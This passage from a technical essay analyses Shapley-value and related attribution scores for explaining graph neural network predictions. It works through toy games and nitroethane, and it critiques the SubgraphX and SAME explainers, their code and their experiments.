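Giving $S$ all the credit would be harmless if nobody else claimed it, but removal scores pay out the same dividend to every member of the set. In the toy network under deletion, the atoms score as follows:

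| | Isolation | Removal | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each oxygen | 1 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Nitrogen | 0 | 10 | 4.33 |
| Near carbon | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Far carbon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total over all five atoms | 2 | 26 | 12 |

The prediction is 12. The removal scores distribute more than twice that, and the isolation scores only a sixth of it.

Zhang and colleagues use this kind of argument to reject both cheap scores for single nodes. A node in isolation has no neighbours to exchange messages with, so its score comes from a GNN that isn't doing any message passing. The nitrogen's 0 in the table is an example. Removal fails in a different situation, when two nodes both matter but either can stand in for the other. Deleting one then changes nothing, and their contribution shows up only when both are missing. (Zhang and colleagues describe such nodes as complementary, but economists would call them substitutes.)

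The argument against removal and isolation scores is weaker for subgraphs than for single nodes. If $S$ contains both substitutes, their joint dividend lies inside $S$ and every score counts it. In nitroethane, the nitro group has an isolation score of 10, a merged-player value of 11 and a removal score of 12. This spread is much smaller than for any of the group's atoms, because only two of the twelve routes leave the group. A well-chosen subgraph therefore improves the removal and isolation scores too, so part of the benefit of moving from nodes to subgraphs doesn't come from Shapley values.

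But the well-chosen subgraph isn't known in advance, so the explainer has to compare many candidates, most of which split up groups of atoms that work together. For the two oxygens without their nitrogen, the three scores are 2, 6.67 and 12. Yuan and colleagues likewise avoid scoring a subgraph by feeding only that subgraph to the GNN, because such a score can't capture interactions between different structures in the graph.

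### When either part is enough, and when both are necessary

Two small games show how much the scores can differ. In both, a molecule consists of two parts, $A$ and $B$, and the full payoff is 0.9. In the first game, either part alone is enough for the 0.9. In the second, both parts must be present. In a third game, included for comparison, each part contributes 0.45 independently.

| | Dividends of $A$, $B$ and $\{A,B\}$ | Isolation, each part | Removal, each part | Shapley, each part |
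|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0.9, 0.9, −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Both needed | 0, 0, 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Independent | 0.45, 0.45, 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When either of two parts is enough for the prediction, the removal score of each is 0, even though deleting both would take away the whole prediction. This is probably not rare. A molecule with two nitro groups could easily behave this way, and *FlowX* states that GNNs generally use redundant information to make predictions. An explainer that maximises the removal score can still find both groups if its size limit leaves room for them, because removing the two together gives 0.9. If there is room for only one, each group scores 0, the same as an irrelevant carbon.

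When both parts are needed, isolation makes the opposite mistake. It gives each part 0, although the prediction would collapse without either of them.

The Shapley value is the same in these two games, "either suffices" and "both needed", because each is the dual of the other. Il Idrissi and colleagues define the dual of a game as the game in which a coalition's payoff is its removal score, $v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$. A game and its dual have the same Shapley values because what a player adds in the dual under one joining order equals what it adds in the original under the reverse order, and the Shapley value averages over all orders. Since removal scores are the isolation scores of the dual game, Shapley values computed from removal scores equal those computed from isolation scores.

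### A part that both cheap scores miss

A part can influence the output and still score zero on both removal and isolation. In the running example, part $a$ has a Shapley value of 0.15, but its payoff alone is 0, and removing it leaves the output at 0.9 because $c$ is still there.

Part $a$ belongs to two sets with nonzero dividends, $\{a,b\}$ with 0.9 and $\{a,b,c\}$ with −0.9. The isolation score excludes both because each has members other than $a$. The removal score includes both at full weight, so they cancel. The Shapley value weights them by 1/2 and 1/3, which gives 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. Of the four coalitions that $a$ can join, it changes the value of only $\{b\}$, and neither the isolation score nor the removal score uses that coalition.

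(This also means that the Shapley value need not lie between the two cheap scores. It does if all dividends that cross the boundary have the same sign, as in the toy network.)

The score of 0.15 for $a$ is useful when the molecule might change. Suppose that a chemist redesigns it by replacing $c$ with something harmless. The model's output stays at 0.9, because $a$ and $b$ now produce it. The chemist could not have predicted this from the single-part scores, which were the same for $a$ and $b$ as for atoms that the model ignores. If the molecule stays as it is, there is a reasonable case that 0 is the better score for $a$, since $a$ makes no difference while $c$ is present.

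Removal and isolation scores can detect the backup if they are computed for the right subgraph. The isolation score of $\{a,b\}$ is 0.9. However, a search that builds subgraphs from promising single parts, or that first discards parts with low scores, might never test this pair.

### Averaging the two scores

Since isolation gives too little credit for joint effects and removal gives too much, the obvious repair is to average them:

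$$A(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ v(S) + v(N) - v(N \setminus S) \right]$$

It needs no more than the same four model calls, and it gives 0.45 to each part in both of the two-part games above.

The average $A(S)$ is the Shapley value of $S$ in a coarser game, where the entire rest of the graph, $R = N \setminus S$, is a single player. The two players can join in either order. $S$ adds $v(S)$ if it joins first and $v(N) - v(R)$ if it joins second, and $A(S)$ is the mean of these two numbers.

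The average gives $S$ half of every dividend that crosses its boundary, however many outside players are involved. The merged-player value gives it $1/(1+k)$ of the dividend, where $k$ is the number of outside players involved, so the two agree when $k$ is 1. If a game has no dividends on sets of three or more players, the average is therefore exactly right for every $S$. Kępczyński and Skibski discuss a natural example, in which a coalition's payoff is the total weight of the edges between its members. Both the average and the merged-player value then count the edges inside $S$ in full and the edges that leave $S$ at half their weight.

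GNNs with several layers do not generally stay within pairs. Even the toy network has dividends on sets of three atoms, and there the average gives the nitrogen 5 instead of 4.33 and each oxygen 4 instead of 3.5. It at least gets the ranking of the atoms right. A game with four parts and two nonzero dividends, 0.6 on $\{a,b,c\}$ and 0.25 on $\{d\}$, shows that this is not guaranteed:

| | Isolation | Removal | Average | Shapley |
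|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$ and $c$, each | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| $d$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.25 | 2.05 | 1.15 | 0.85 |

The average ranks $a$ above $d$, the reverse of the Shapley ranking. The full payoff is 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85, and only the Shapley values add up to it. The average's error grows with the size of the interacting set. If a benzene ring has a dividend that requires all six carbons, the average gives half of it to each carbon, for a total of three times the dividend.

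I don't think the Shapley ranking is correct for every purpose. If a chemist can change only one part and wants the largest drop in the prediction, $a$ is the right choice because it has the highest removal score. The Shapley value divides the prediction into credits that add up. The average of the removal and isolation scores was meant to do that with less computation, but in this game its credits total about a third too much. It also gives part $a$ of the running example a 0, because both of that part's scores are 0.

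Some of the measures in the GNN literature combine the two cheap scores in similar ways. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, discuss one that subtracts Inverse Fidelity from Fidelity. On a single graph, with the same masking throughout, this comes to

$$\left[v(N) - v(N \setminus S)\right] - \left[v(N) - v(S)\right] = v(S) - v(N \setminus S) = 2A(S) - v(N)$$

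Since $v(N)$ is the same for every candidate subgraph, the difference ranks subgraphs in the same order as the average does, so it also puts $a$ above $d$ in the four-part game.

Another combination is the characterization score, which comes from *GraphFramEx*, a framework for evaluating explainers. The documentation page PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.characterization_score* gives the formula, a weighted harmonic mean of Fidelity and one minus Inverse Fidelity. With equal weights,

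$$\text{characterization} = \frac{2}{\dfrac{1}{\text{Fidelity}} + \dfrac{1}{1 - \text{Inverse Fidelity}}}$$

In the four-part game, the characterization score gives 0.24 to $a$ and 0.31 to $d$, ranking them in the same order as the Shapley value. But the score is a harmonic mean, so it is 0 whenever either of its terms is 0. When either of two parts is enough for the prediction, both have a Fidelity of 0 and therefore a characterization score of 0. In the running example, $c$ also scores 0, although it has the largest Shapley value. That may be acceptable for testing finished explanations that should be both necessary and sufficient, but the score would fail as a substitute for the Shapley value on any prediction where one part can replace another.

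Zheng and colleagues object to these measures because of the out-of-distribution problem: the fragments left after masking can look nothing like whole molecules. Apart from the empty graph's output, the isolation score depends only on the model's output for one such fragment. In the merged-player value, the same output has a weight of only $1/p$ in a game with $p$ players, or 1/26 for the five-atom subgraph mentioned above. A single erratic output therefore distorts the merged-player value much less, though averaging can't correct an error that most fragments share.

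### Giving credit for an interaction without revealing it

Yuan and colleagues say that Shapley values capture the interactions among graph structures, while Muschalik and colleagues say that the values give no insight into joint contributions. Both statements are defensible. The Shapley value includes joint effects when it assigns credit, which the isolation score does not. But the result is one number per player, which doesn't show where the credit came from. Two parts could each have a value of 0.45 whether they are substitutes, need each other, or have nothing to do with each other.

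Oddly enough, the cheap scores do better here if one looks at both. The removal score minus the isolation score is the total of all dividends that cross the boundary of $S$:

$$\left[v(N) - v(N \setminus S)\right] - v(S) = \sum_{T \text{ crosses the boundary of } S} m(T)$$

The left side is the interaction formula from the discussion of probabilities and logits, applied to $S$ and the rest of the graph. It is −0.9 when either part suffices, +0.9 when both are needed, and 0 when the parts are independent. Computing this difference takes only four more model calls, so anyone who has already used thousands to estimate a Shapley value might as well report both.

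However, the difference gives only the net effect. For part $a$ of the running example, it is 0 because the synergy with $b$ cancels the redundancy with $c$. Separating the two requires the dividends or an interaction index, which scores chosen sets of players for synergy or redundancy.

The loss of information also affects the merged-player value. Kępczyński and Skibski give an example with four players and two dividends of 1, on $\{1,2\}$ and on $\{3,4\}$. One can think of two motifs with two atoms each, where each motif works only if it is complete. Compare a subgraph that consists of one whole motif with one that takes half of each:

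| Subgraph | Isolation | Removal | Merged-player value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{1,2\}$, one whole motif | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\{1,3\}$, half of each motif | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ have the same merged-player value, because $\{1,2\}$ gets one dividend in full and $\{1,3\}$ gets half of each of two dividends. An explainer that searches for the highest merged-player value would therefore not rank the complete motif higher, although most people would surely find it the better explanation. Requiring connected subgraphs would often exclude $\{1,3\}$, but two motifs can also be neighbours. The removal and isolation scores both distinguish the pairs, but they rank them in opposite orders.

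Kępczyński and Skibski use the example to argue for replacing merging with a different rule, the Union Shapley value. It removes the members of a group one at a time and adds up each member's Shapley value in the game just before its removal. The total doesn't depend on the order of removal. For $\{1,2\}$, player 1 has a value of 0.5, and player 2 has a value of 0 after player 1 is removed, so the total is 0.5. For $\{1,3\}$, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, because removing player 1 doesn't change player 3's value.

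The rule thus prefers the two halves. That makes sense for finding the group whose loss would do the most damage, but someone who wants the explanation to show a complete motif needs the opposite preference. Kępczyński and Skibski did not test the rule on GNNs. More generally, they distinguish scores for what a group is worth from scores for the synergy among its members. In a game without interactions, a group's worth is the sum of its members' payoffs while its synergy is zero, so no single number can measure both.

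### When the shortcuts are enough

If no dividend crosses the boundary of $S$, the isolation score, the removal score and the merged-player value all equal the sum of the dividends inside $S$. In that case $S$ adds the same amount, $v(S)$, to every coalition of the other players. The toy network has no crossing dividends when masking sets features to zero and leaves the bonds in place. The output is then a weighted sum of the atoms' features, so the atoms don't interact, and each oxygen scores 6 on all three measures. In such cases the isolation score gives the exact Shapley value with two model calls.

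Comparing the removal and isolation scores can't confirm that the condition holds. If they differ, some dividend crosses the boundary, but they can also be equal because the crossing dividends cancel, as they do for part $a$.

Muschalik and colleagues prove that if a GNN's pooling and output layer are both linear, a set of nodes has a dividend of zero unless it fits inside a single node's receptive field. In a network with $L$ layers, two atoms in the same receptive field are at most $2L$ bonds apart, so with three layers, atoms seven or more bonds apart never share a dividend. A part with no bonds to the rest of the graph, such as one ion of a salt, has no crossing dividends, so the shortcuts are exact for it.

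Most candidate subgraphs have bonds to the rest of the graph, and for them the theorem limits how far the crossing dividends can reach, but not how strong they are. Heidari and Rabusseau cite a theoretical result that the interaction between two sides of a graph can be more complex when more walks along the edges cross from one side to the other. I extrapolate from this that the shortcuts are probably safer for a group attached to a molecule by a single bond, like the nitro group in nitroethane, than for a piece cut out of several fused rings, though the strength of the interactions also depends on what the network has learned.

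The linearity condition matters in practice. Muschalik and colleagues trained two versions of a two-layer graph convolutional network on the Mutagenicity dataset, one with a linear readout and one with a small neural network instead. The two versions performed about equally well, but the second had nonzero dividends on sets of atoms that no receptive field contained. With such a readout, even parts at opposite ends of a large molecule can interact.

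Using probabilities as the payoff has a similar effect, because converting logits to probabilities is a nonlinear last step. When two groups of atoms each add 3 to the logit, no coalition containing atoms from both groups has a nonzero dividend on the logit scale, so the removal and isolation scores equal the Shapley values. On the probability scale, with a starting logit of −4, each group's isolation score is 0.25, but its Shapley value is 0.43.

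## Scoring a subgraph as a single player and searching for the best one

The shortcuts are not exact for most candidate subgraphs, so an explainer has to estimate the merged-player values of those subgraphs. SubgraphX does this for many candidates per graph. It merges each candidate's nodes into one player, keeps only nearby nodes as the other players, samples coalitions of those other players, and averages the candidate's marginal contributions. This average is the reward in a search that prunes the graph one node at a time.

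### Merging is not adding

In the running example, merging $a$ and $b$ leaves two players, the pair and $c$. The pair adds 0.9 if it joins before $c$ and nothing if it joins after, so its value is 0.45. The separate values of $a$ and $b$ sum to only 0.30, because as separate players they both join before $c$ in a third of the orders, compared with half when they are merged.

Dividends show where the gap comes from in general. For a set $T$ that touches the candidate $S$, let $t$ be the number of members of $T$ and $s$ the number of those inside $S$. The merged player gets $1/(1+t-s)$ of the dividend, while the members' separate shares sum to $s/t$. Subtracting gives

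$$\phi(S) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = -\sum_{T \cap S \neq \emptyset} m(T)\, \frac{(s-1)(t-s)}{t\,(t-s+1)}$$

A set contributes to the gap only if it has at least two members inside $S$ and at least one outside. For $\{a,b\}$ the only such set is $\{a,b,c\}$, whose dividend of −0.9 raises the merged value above the sum of the separate values by 0.9/6 = 0.15. In the toy network under deletion the dividends are positive, so the merged value is lower than the sum. The nitro group is worth 11 as one player, but its atoms' values sum to 11.33. Zheng, Deng and Zhang, in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, call this mismatch an attribution conflict and point out that existing methods offer little theoretical guidance on how to group the inputs.

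Merging also affects which candidate wins. These are the scores for all candidates of one or two parts:

| Candidate | $\{a\}$ or $\{b\}$ | $\{c\}$ | $\{a,b\}$ | $\{a,c\}$ or $\{b,c\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of members' values | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Merged-player value | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Each candidate subgraph has its own game, so the scores of different candidates need not add up to the whole graph's payoff. For example, the scores of $\{c\}$ and $\{a,b\}$ add up to 1.05, but the whole molecule's payoff is 0.9.

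The highest-scoring candidate consists of $c$ and one member of the backup pair. When $a$ and $c$ form a single player, $b$ can never appear with $a$ unless $c$ is also present, so the backup pair cannot lower the candidate's score. This result is defensible because removing $a$ and $c$ together brings the output to 0, while removing $c$ alone does not. But someone who sees $a$ and $c$ highlighted together would probably conclude that they cooperate, even though their joint dividend is 0.

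If no dividend is negative, adding a node never lowers the merged-player value, because each fraction $1/(1+|T \setminus S|)$ stays the same or grows. The size limit then determines how large the explanation is, and the score determines only which nodes are in it.

### Estimating the score

An exact value needs every coalition of the other players, so Yuan and colleagues make two approximations. First, they keep as players only the candidate and the nodes within $L$ hops of it, where $L$ is the number of GNN layers. Their reasoning is that a subgraph mostly interacts with nodes in this range (though atoms up to $2L$ bonds apart can share a dividend). Second, they sample $T$ coalitions $S_1, \dots, S_T$ of these players and take a plain average:

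$$\hat\phi(S) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[ f(S_t \cup S) - f(S_t) \right]$$

Here $f$ is the predicted probability of the class being explained when the features of every node outside the bracketed set are set to zero. With $T = 100$, each score takes 200 model calls.

Estimates from a hundred samples are still noisy. The pair $\{a,b\}$ adds either 0.9 or 0 with equal probability, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.45 and the average has a standard error of 0.045. If two candidates had similarly variable contributions and their true scores differed by 0.05, the estimates would rank them in the wrong order about one time in five. A search that keeps the highest of several hundred noisy scores will also tend to pick a candidate whose score was overestimated. Scoring the last few candidates again with fresh samples would help guard against these errors and take little extra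 computation.

### Random orders and random subsets

The published algorithm samples a coalition from the other players but doesn't specify the probability of each coalition. The estimated score depends on these probabilities because the formula is a plain average, with no weights to correct for them.

One way to sample a coalition is to shuffle all the players and take those ahead of the candidate. This gives the Shapley value by definition and makes all coalition sizes equally likely. The course notes *SHAP Computation* likewise describe the weights in the Shapley formula as the probabilities of drawing each coalition.

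The trap is to flip a coin for each player instead. That seems just as random, and it gives every subset the same chance. But the average then converges to the Banzhaf value, a different index, which weights all coalitions equally. Part $a$ of the running example contributes only when it joins $\{b\}$, and that coalition has a probability of 1/6 under random orders and 1/4 under coin flips:

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Total |
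|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random orders (Shapley) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Random subsets (Banzhaf) | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.675 | 1.125 |

The Banzhaf values don't add up to the payoff of 0.9. A test on the merged pair $\{a,b\}$ wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both methods give 0.45 when there is only one other player.

The difference grows with the number of players. With 20 other nodes, random orders produce a coalition of four or fewer of them 24% of the time, compared with 0.6% for coin flips. With 100 samples, coin flips would therefore usually miss these small coalitions, and the large ones too.

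The effect on dividends is just as large. If a set has $k$ members outside the candidate, the candidate receives $1/(k+1)$ of the dividend under random orders, as before, but $1/2^k$ under coin flips, the chance that all $k$ are already present. With five outside members, these shares are 1/6 and 1/32. A candidate that yields 1.0 only together with three other nodes would score 0.25 under random orders and 0.125 under coin flips, so the sampling method determines whether it ranks above or below a candidate that yields 0.2 by itself.

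The Banzhaf value may not be a bad score for a search. SubgraphX never adds up the values of different players, so the usual objection to the Banzhaf value, that it violates efficiency, matters little here. The choice between Banzhaf and Shapley values depends on how much weight coalitions of different sizes should get. Still, a method described as computing Shapley values should compute them.

### What the code computes

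Yuan and colleagues released SubgraphX as part of DIG, a library for deep learning on graphs. By default, SubgraphX uses a scorer named `mc_l_shapley`, which DIG imports from a separate file. The GitHub release of EiX-GNN, another explainer, contains a file that is almost certainly a copy, since it has all the functions DIG imports, under the same names. In that file, `mc_l_shapley` shuffles the players and takes those ahead of the candidate subgraph as the coalition. The version of SubgraphX in DGL, another graph library, does the same. Both therefore estimate Shapley values, and the DIG version very probably does too.

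The code also differs from the published algorithm in how it treats nodes beyond the $L$-hop region. The paper always sets their features to zero, while the EiX-GNN file and DGL always keep them. If $c$ in the running example were too far from $a$ and $b$ to count as a player, the pair $\{a,b\}$ would score 0.9 by the paper's rule and 0 by the code's rule, compared with its merged-player value of 0.45.

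The EiX-GNN file also includes an alternative to zero features, named `split`, which removes the absent nodes' edges but keeps the nodes and their features in the graph. The readout therefore still counts those nodes, unlike in the deletion game.

DGL also expands the region by one hop fewer than the number of layers it is given, so a three-layer GNN gets a two-hop region. In its variant for graphs with several types of nodes, the code adds the candidate to the mask that should exclude it. This reverses the sign of every score, so the search looks for the subgraph with the lowest value.

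### Searching by pruning

A graph of 25 nodes can have too many connected subgraphs to score them all. SubgraphX explores them with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from programs that play Go. Each state in the search is a connected subgraph, and each move removes one node and its edges. If this splits the subgraph, the search keeps only the largest connected piece. Each iteration starts from the whole graph and ends when the subgraph is small enough, and the search runs for 20 iterations.

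At each state, the search scores the subgraphs that the available moves lead to, and picks the move

$$a^* = \underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \left[ Q(a) + \lambda\, R(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(b)}}{1 + C(a)} \right]$$

where $R(a)$ is the estimated Shapley value of the subgraph that move $a$ leads to, $C(a)$ is how often the search has chosen $a$ from this state, and $Q(a)$ is the average score of the final subgraphs that those visits reached. The first term favours moves that have led to good results. The second favours moves that look good immediately but have had few visits. Yuan and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5 for two of their models and to 10 for the others.

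Suppose there are two moves, $x$ with $R = 0.5$ and $y$ with $R = 0.4$, $\lambda = 10$, and the search has tried $x$ once and reached a final score of 0.6. Then $x$ gets $0.6 + 10 \times 0.5 \times 1/2 = 3.1$ and $y$ gets $0 + 10 \times 0.4 \times 1 = 4.0$, so the search tries $y$ next. If $y$ leads to a final score of 0.3, the totals become 4.1 for $x$ and 3.1 for $y$, and the search returns to $x$.

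In both rounds the second term is much larger than the first. A final score is a difference between probabilities, so it can't exceed 1, whereas $\lambda$ multiplies the second term by 10. With a dozen moves to choose from and only 20 iterations, the averages probably have little influence on the first move. When the search reaches a state whose moves it has never visited, all the counts are 0, which makes both terms 0. Every move then ties, and the scores the search has just computed don't affect the choice.

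This is less wasteful than it seems, because the search has still scored every subgraph one move away. DIG picks its final answer from all the scored subgraphs up to a size limit, including those the search never moved to. The paper's algorithm and DGL choose only from the small subgraphs where a run can end.

To save time, SubgraphX considers only 12 moves at each state. It ranks the nodes by degree (their number of neighbours) and tries either the 12 lowest or the 12 highest. Nitroethane shows the trade-off. Its highest-degree atoms are the nitrogen, with three neighbours, and the carbon next to it, with two. Removing this near carbon also cuts off the far carbon, so the search reaches the nitro group in one move. But if it removes the nitrogen, the largest remaining piece is the two carbons, and the search can't reach the nitro group from there. Pruning low-degree atoms first reaches the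 nitro group in two moves, removing the far carbon and then the near one.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two orders on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, using explanations of fewer than 15 atoms:

| Nodes to prune first | Time per molecule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest degree | 107.2 s | 0.661 |
| Highest degree | 21.5 s | 0.610 |

Starting with high-degree nodes is five times faster and loses about 0.05 in Fidelity. They chose the slower order for all their models except the one on BA-Shape, a single graph of 700 nodes. The two libraries have different defaults, so "SubgraphX with default settings" doesn't identify one method:

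| | Paper | DIG | DGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Samples per score | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Moves per state | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| Nodes to prune first | Lowest degree (one exception) | Lowest degree | Highest degree |

For a prediction about a single node, the same search starts from the nodes within $L$ hops of the target, and the target always keeps its features.

### The experiments

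Yuan and colleagues tested SubgraphX on five datasets and three types of GNN: graph convolutional networks (GCN), graph attention networks (GAT), which learn how much weight to give each neighbour, and graph isomorphism networks (GIN), which apply a small neural network to the neighbours' sum. This made six settings:

| Dataset | Task | GNN | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | Is the molecule mutagenic? | GCN | 0.92 |
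| MUTAG | Same | GIN | 1.00 |
| BBBP | Does the molecule cross the blood–brain barrier? | GCN | 0.86 |
| Graph-SST2 | Is the sentence positive or negative? | GAT | 0.88 |
| BA-2Motifs | Which motif does the graph contain? | GCN | 0.99 |
| BA-Shape | What is the node's position in a motif, if any? | GCN | 0.96 |

They compared it with two established explainers that select edges. GNNExplainer optimises a mask over the edges and features of each graph separately. PGExplainer trains a network once, on the whole dataset, to predict which edges matter. The most informative comparison here is with a third method, MCTS_GNN, which runs the same tree search but scores each subgraph by the GNN's output on that subgraph alone (the isolation score).

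SubgraphX had the highest Fidelity at similar Sparsity in five of the six settings. PGExplainer was slightly ahead on BA-Shape. MCTS_GNN uses the same search as SubgraphX, so its lower results suggest that the Shapley score itself helps.

However, Fidelity is the removal score, which gives SubgraphX an advantage over MCTS_GNN. SubgraphX's merged-player value includes some of the joint effects that removal destroys. MCTS_GNN maximises the isolation score, which includes none of them, so it will do worse on a test of removal. The experiment shows that Shapley scoring finds subgraphs whose removal does more damage, but not that these subgraphs are better explanations in general. A comparison on Inverse Fidelity might have favoured MCTS_GNN.

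The evaluation lacks a comparison with the same search using the removal score as the reward. That search would optimise Fidelity directly, with one model call per candidate once the full prediction is known. It seems likely to match or beat SubgraphX on Fidelity, and if it did, the argument for Shapley values would have to rest on something other than this test.

For a negative film review in the paper, SubgraphX selected the phrase "missing is its spirit", while the other explainers picked words such as "violates" from elsewhere in the sentence. On two mutagenic molecules, SubgraphX selected the carbon rings. MCTS_GNN also found the key parts but added several extra bonds. Chemists associate both carbon rings and nitro groups with mutagenicity, so these explanations are plausible, but plausibility is only indirect evidence of what the GNN used.

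### Where the time goes

The timing experiment also used 50 BBBP molecules with an average of 25 atoms. The times are averages per molecule on one GPU:

| Method | Time | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| Without the $L$-hop cut | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| With the cut, without sampling | Over 10 hours | – |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

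SubgraphX took almost five times as long as GNNExplainer and reached about three times its Fidelity. Sampling is necessary because, even with the cut, enumerating the coalitions took more than ten hours per molecule.

The benefit of the $L$-hop cut is much less certain. Yuan and colleagues credit their approximation with making SubgraphX 11 times faster, but the version without the cut used 1,000 samples per score and SubgraphX used 100. That difference alone accounts for a factor of about ten. The cut doesn't reduce the computation per sample, since the GNN still processes the whole graph with some features set to zero.

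The run without the cut used more samples because it draws from all the nodes. But the standard error depends on how much the contributions vary, not directly on the number of players. In a 25-atom molecule, the three-hop neighbourhood of a mid-sized candidate probably covers most of the other atoms. The table has no row for 100 samples without the cut, and such a run might well have taken about 80 seconds and found equally good explanations.

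### Explanations in several pieces

SubgraphX can return only one connected subgraph, so if a molecule has two distant nitro groups, it has to leave one out or include the carbons between them. *SAME* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2023) removes this restriction with a two-phase search.

The first phase builds subgraphs up from single nodes rather than cutting down a larger graph. It adds one neighbouring node at a time, up to a maximum of two to five nodes depending on the dataset. The selection rule has the same form as in SubgraphX. After 20 iterations, the method keeps the seven highest-scoring subgraphs.

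The second phase runs another tree search for 10 iterations. Each move adds a whole piece to the explanation, and the pieces don't have to be connected to each other. The result is the highest-scoring combination within the size limit, or a single piece if no combination scores higher.

Ye and colleagues hardly change the score. They use the same $L$-hop approximation with zero features, and treat all the pieces of a combination as one player. Two distant nitro groups that can replace each other would each get 0.45 alone and 0.9 together, as in the earlier game where either part suffices. Their pseudocode also doesn't specify whether sampling a set "randomly" means using random orders or coin flips.

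Keeping only seven pieces can discard parts that matter mainly in combination. For such parts, the Shapley score is a better filter than the isolation score, which would give 0 to each of two distant parts that are both required for the prediction. The backup parts $a$ and $b$ of the running example score 0.15 each, so they would be more likely to be discarded in a large molecule with many higher-scoring pieces.

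Ye and colleagues compared the two methods on GCNs, averaging Fidelity over Sparsity levels from 0.5 to 0.8. (Graph-SST5 is a version of the sentence dataset with five classes.)

| Dataset | Fidelity, SubgraphX | Fidelity, SAME | Time, SubgraphX | Time, SAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | 0.433 | 0.489 | 26.7 s | 7.9 s |
| MUTAG | 0.379 | 0.702 | 151.8 s | 5.7 s |
| Graph-SST2 | 0.262 | 0.373 | 36.5 s | 6.1 s |
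| Graph-SST5 | 0.283 | 0.393 | 71.3 s | 8.8 s |
| BA-2Motifs | 0.493 | 0.549 | 85.5 s | 8.2 s |
| BA-Shapes | 0.181 | 0.214 | 162.8 s | 14.1 s |

SAME was better and faster on every dataset. The speed makes sense because building a five-atom piece takes five steps, while pruning a 25-atom molecule to five atoms can take 20.

The gain in Fidelity is by far the largest on MUTAG, where molecules often have more than one nitro group. GStarX, which also allows disconnected explanations, reached 0.656 on MUTAG, so the connectedness requirement probably lowered SubgraphX's score there. Allowing disconnected explanations isn't enough by itself to ensure high Fidelity, though, since GStarX scored much lower than SubgraphX on BBBP (0.117 against 0.433).

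On Inverse Fidelity, at least one other explainer beat SAME on every dataset. SAME did better than SubgraphX on MUTAG and the two sentence datasets, and worse on the other three. Its explanations are better at disrupting the prediction when they are removed than at preserving it when they are kept on their own.

A smaller experiment on 30 sentences from Graph-SST5 measured how connectedness affects Fidelity. With seven pieces to choose from, Fidelity was 0.394 when each piece was a single word and 0.359 when pieces could have up to five words. Ye and colleagues still chose larger pieces for their main experiments because scattered nodes are hard for people to interpret. They tuned the piece size by looking at the resulting explanations. This is reasonable for a tool meant for human readers, but it makes the tidy examples in their paper weak evidence that the method finds tidy explanations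 without such tuning.

They also prove a bound on how far the search result can fall short of the best explanation. The bound assumes that similar subgraphs have similar scores, but merged-player values can badly violate that assumption. In the running example, adding $c$ to $\{a\}$ raises the score from 0.15 to 0.90.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the fairness axioms no longer hold for their approximate scores, and the same is true of SubgraphX. Sampling is the lesser problem, because an average over random joining orders is correct in expectation and more samples bring it closer to the exact value. More samples don't reduce the error from leaving out distant players.

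## Deciding which coalitions the graph allows

The weights in the Shapley formula depend only on the size of a coalition. When it scores the near carbon in nitroethane, the formula gives the same weight to the coalition of an oxygen and the nitrogen next to it as to the coalition of an oxygen and the far carbon, three bonds away. Zhang and colleagues think this makes the Shapley value a poor fit for GNNs, which pass information along edges. They want a "structure-aware" score, whose weights depend on which nodes are linked.

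In their main example, the model classifies the sentence "is still quite good-natured and not a bad way to spend ..." as positive. The words are nodes, and a grammar parser supplies the edges. The Shapley value of "good" includes what the word adds to a coalition containing only "not". That pair looks like "not good", which lowers the score of "good", even though no edge connects the two words and "not" negates "bad".

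The $L$-hop cut in SubgraphX uses the graph, but this objection still applies because disconnected coalitions inside the region it keeps get the same weight as connected ones of the same size.

### The Myerson value

Game theorists met the same problem with human players. Two parties on opposite wings of a parliament may refuse to govern together, yet both may join a government that includes a party from the centre. Myerson (1977), in *Graphs and Cooperation in Games*, described such restrictions with a graph whose nodes are the players. A coalition that isn't connected falls apart into its connected components, and it earns the sum of their payoffs:

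$$v^G(S) = \sum_{C \in S/G} v(C)$$

Here $S/G$ is the set of connected components of $S$, using only edges between members of $S$. The Myerson value is the Shapley value of the game $v^G$. The review *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) gives the rationale that players in a disconnected coalition cannot communicate, so they cannot achieve the coalition's payoff.

The running example has had no edges so far. Suppose its parts form the chain $a$–$b$–$c$. The only disconnected coalition is $\{a,c\}$, and its components' scores add up to 0 + 0.9 = 0.9, the same as before, so the values stay at 0.15, 0.15 and 0.60.

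Now suppose the chain is $a$–$c$–$b$. The disconnected coalition, $\{a,b\}$, used to earn 0.9 and now earns 0 + 0 = 0. The payoff is 0.9 exactly when $c$ is present, so $c$ gets 0.90 and the other two get 0.

The model's outputs are the same in both cases, and only the connections between nodes differ. In the second chain, the explanation omits the backup pair. The omission matters to a chemist who replaces $c$ with something harmless, because the replacement still links $a$ to $b$ and the prediction stays at 0.9.

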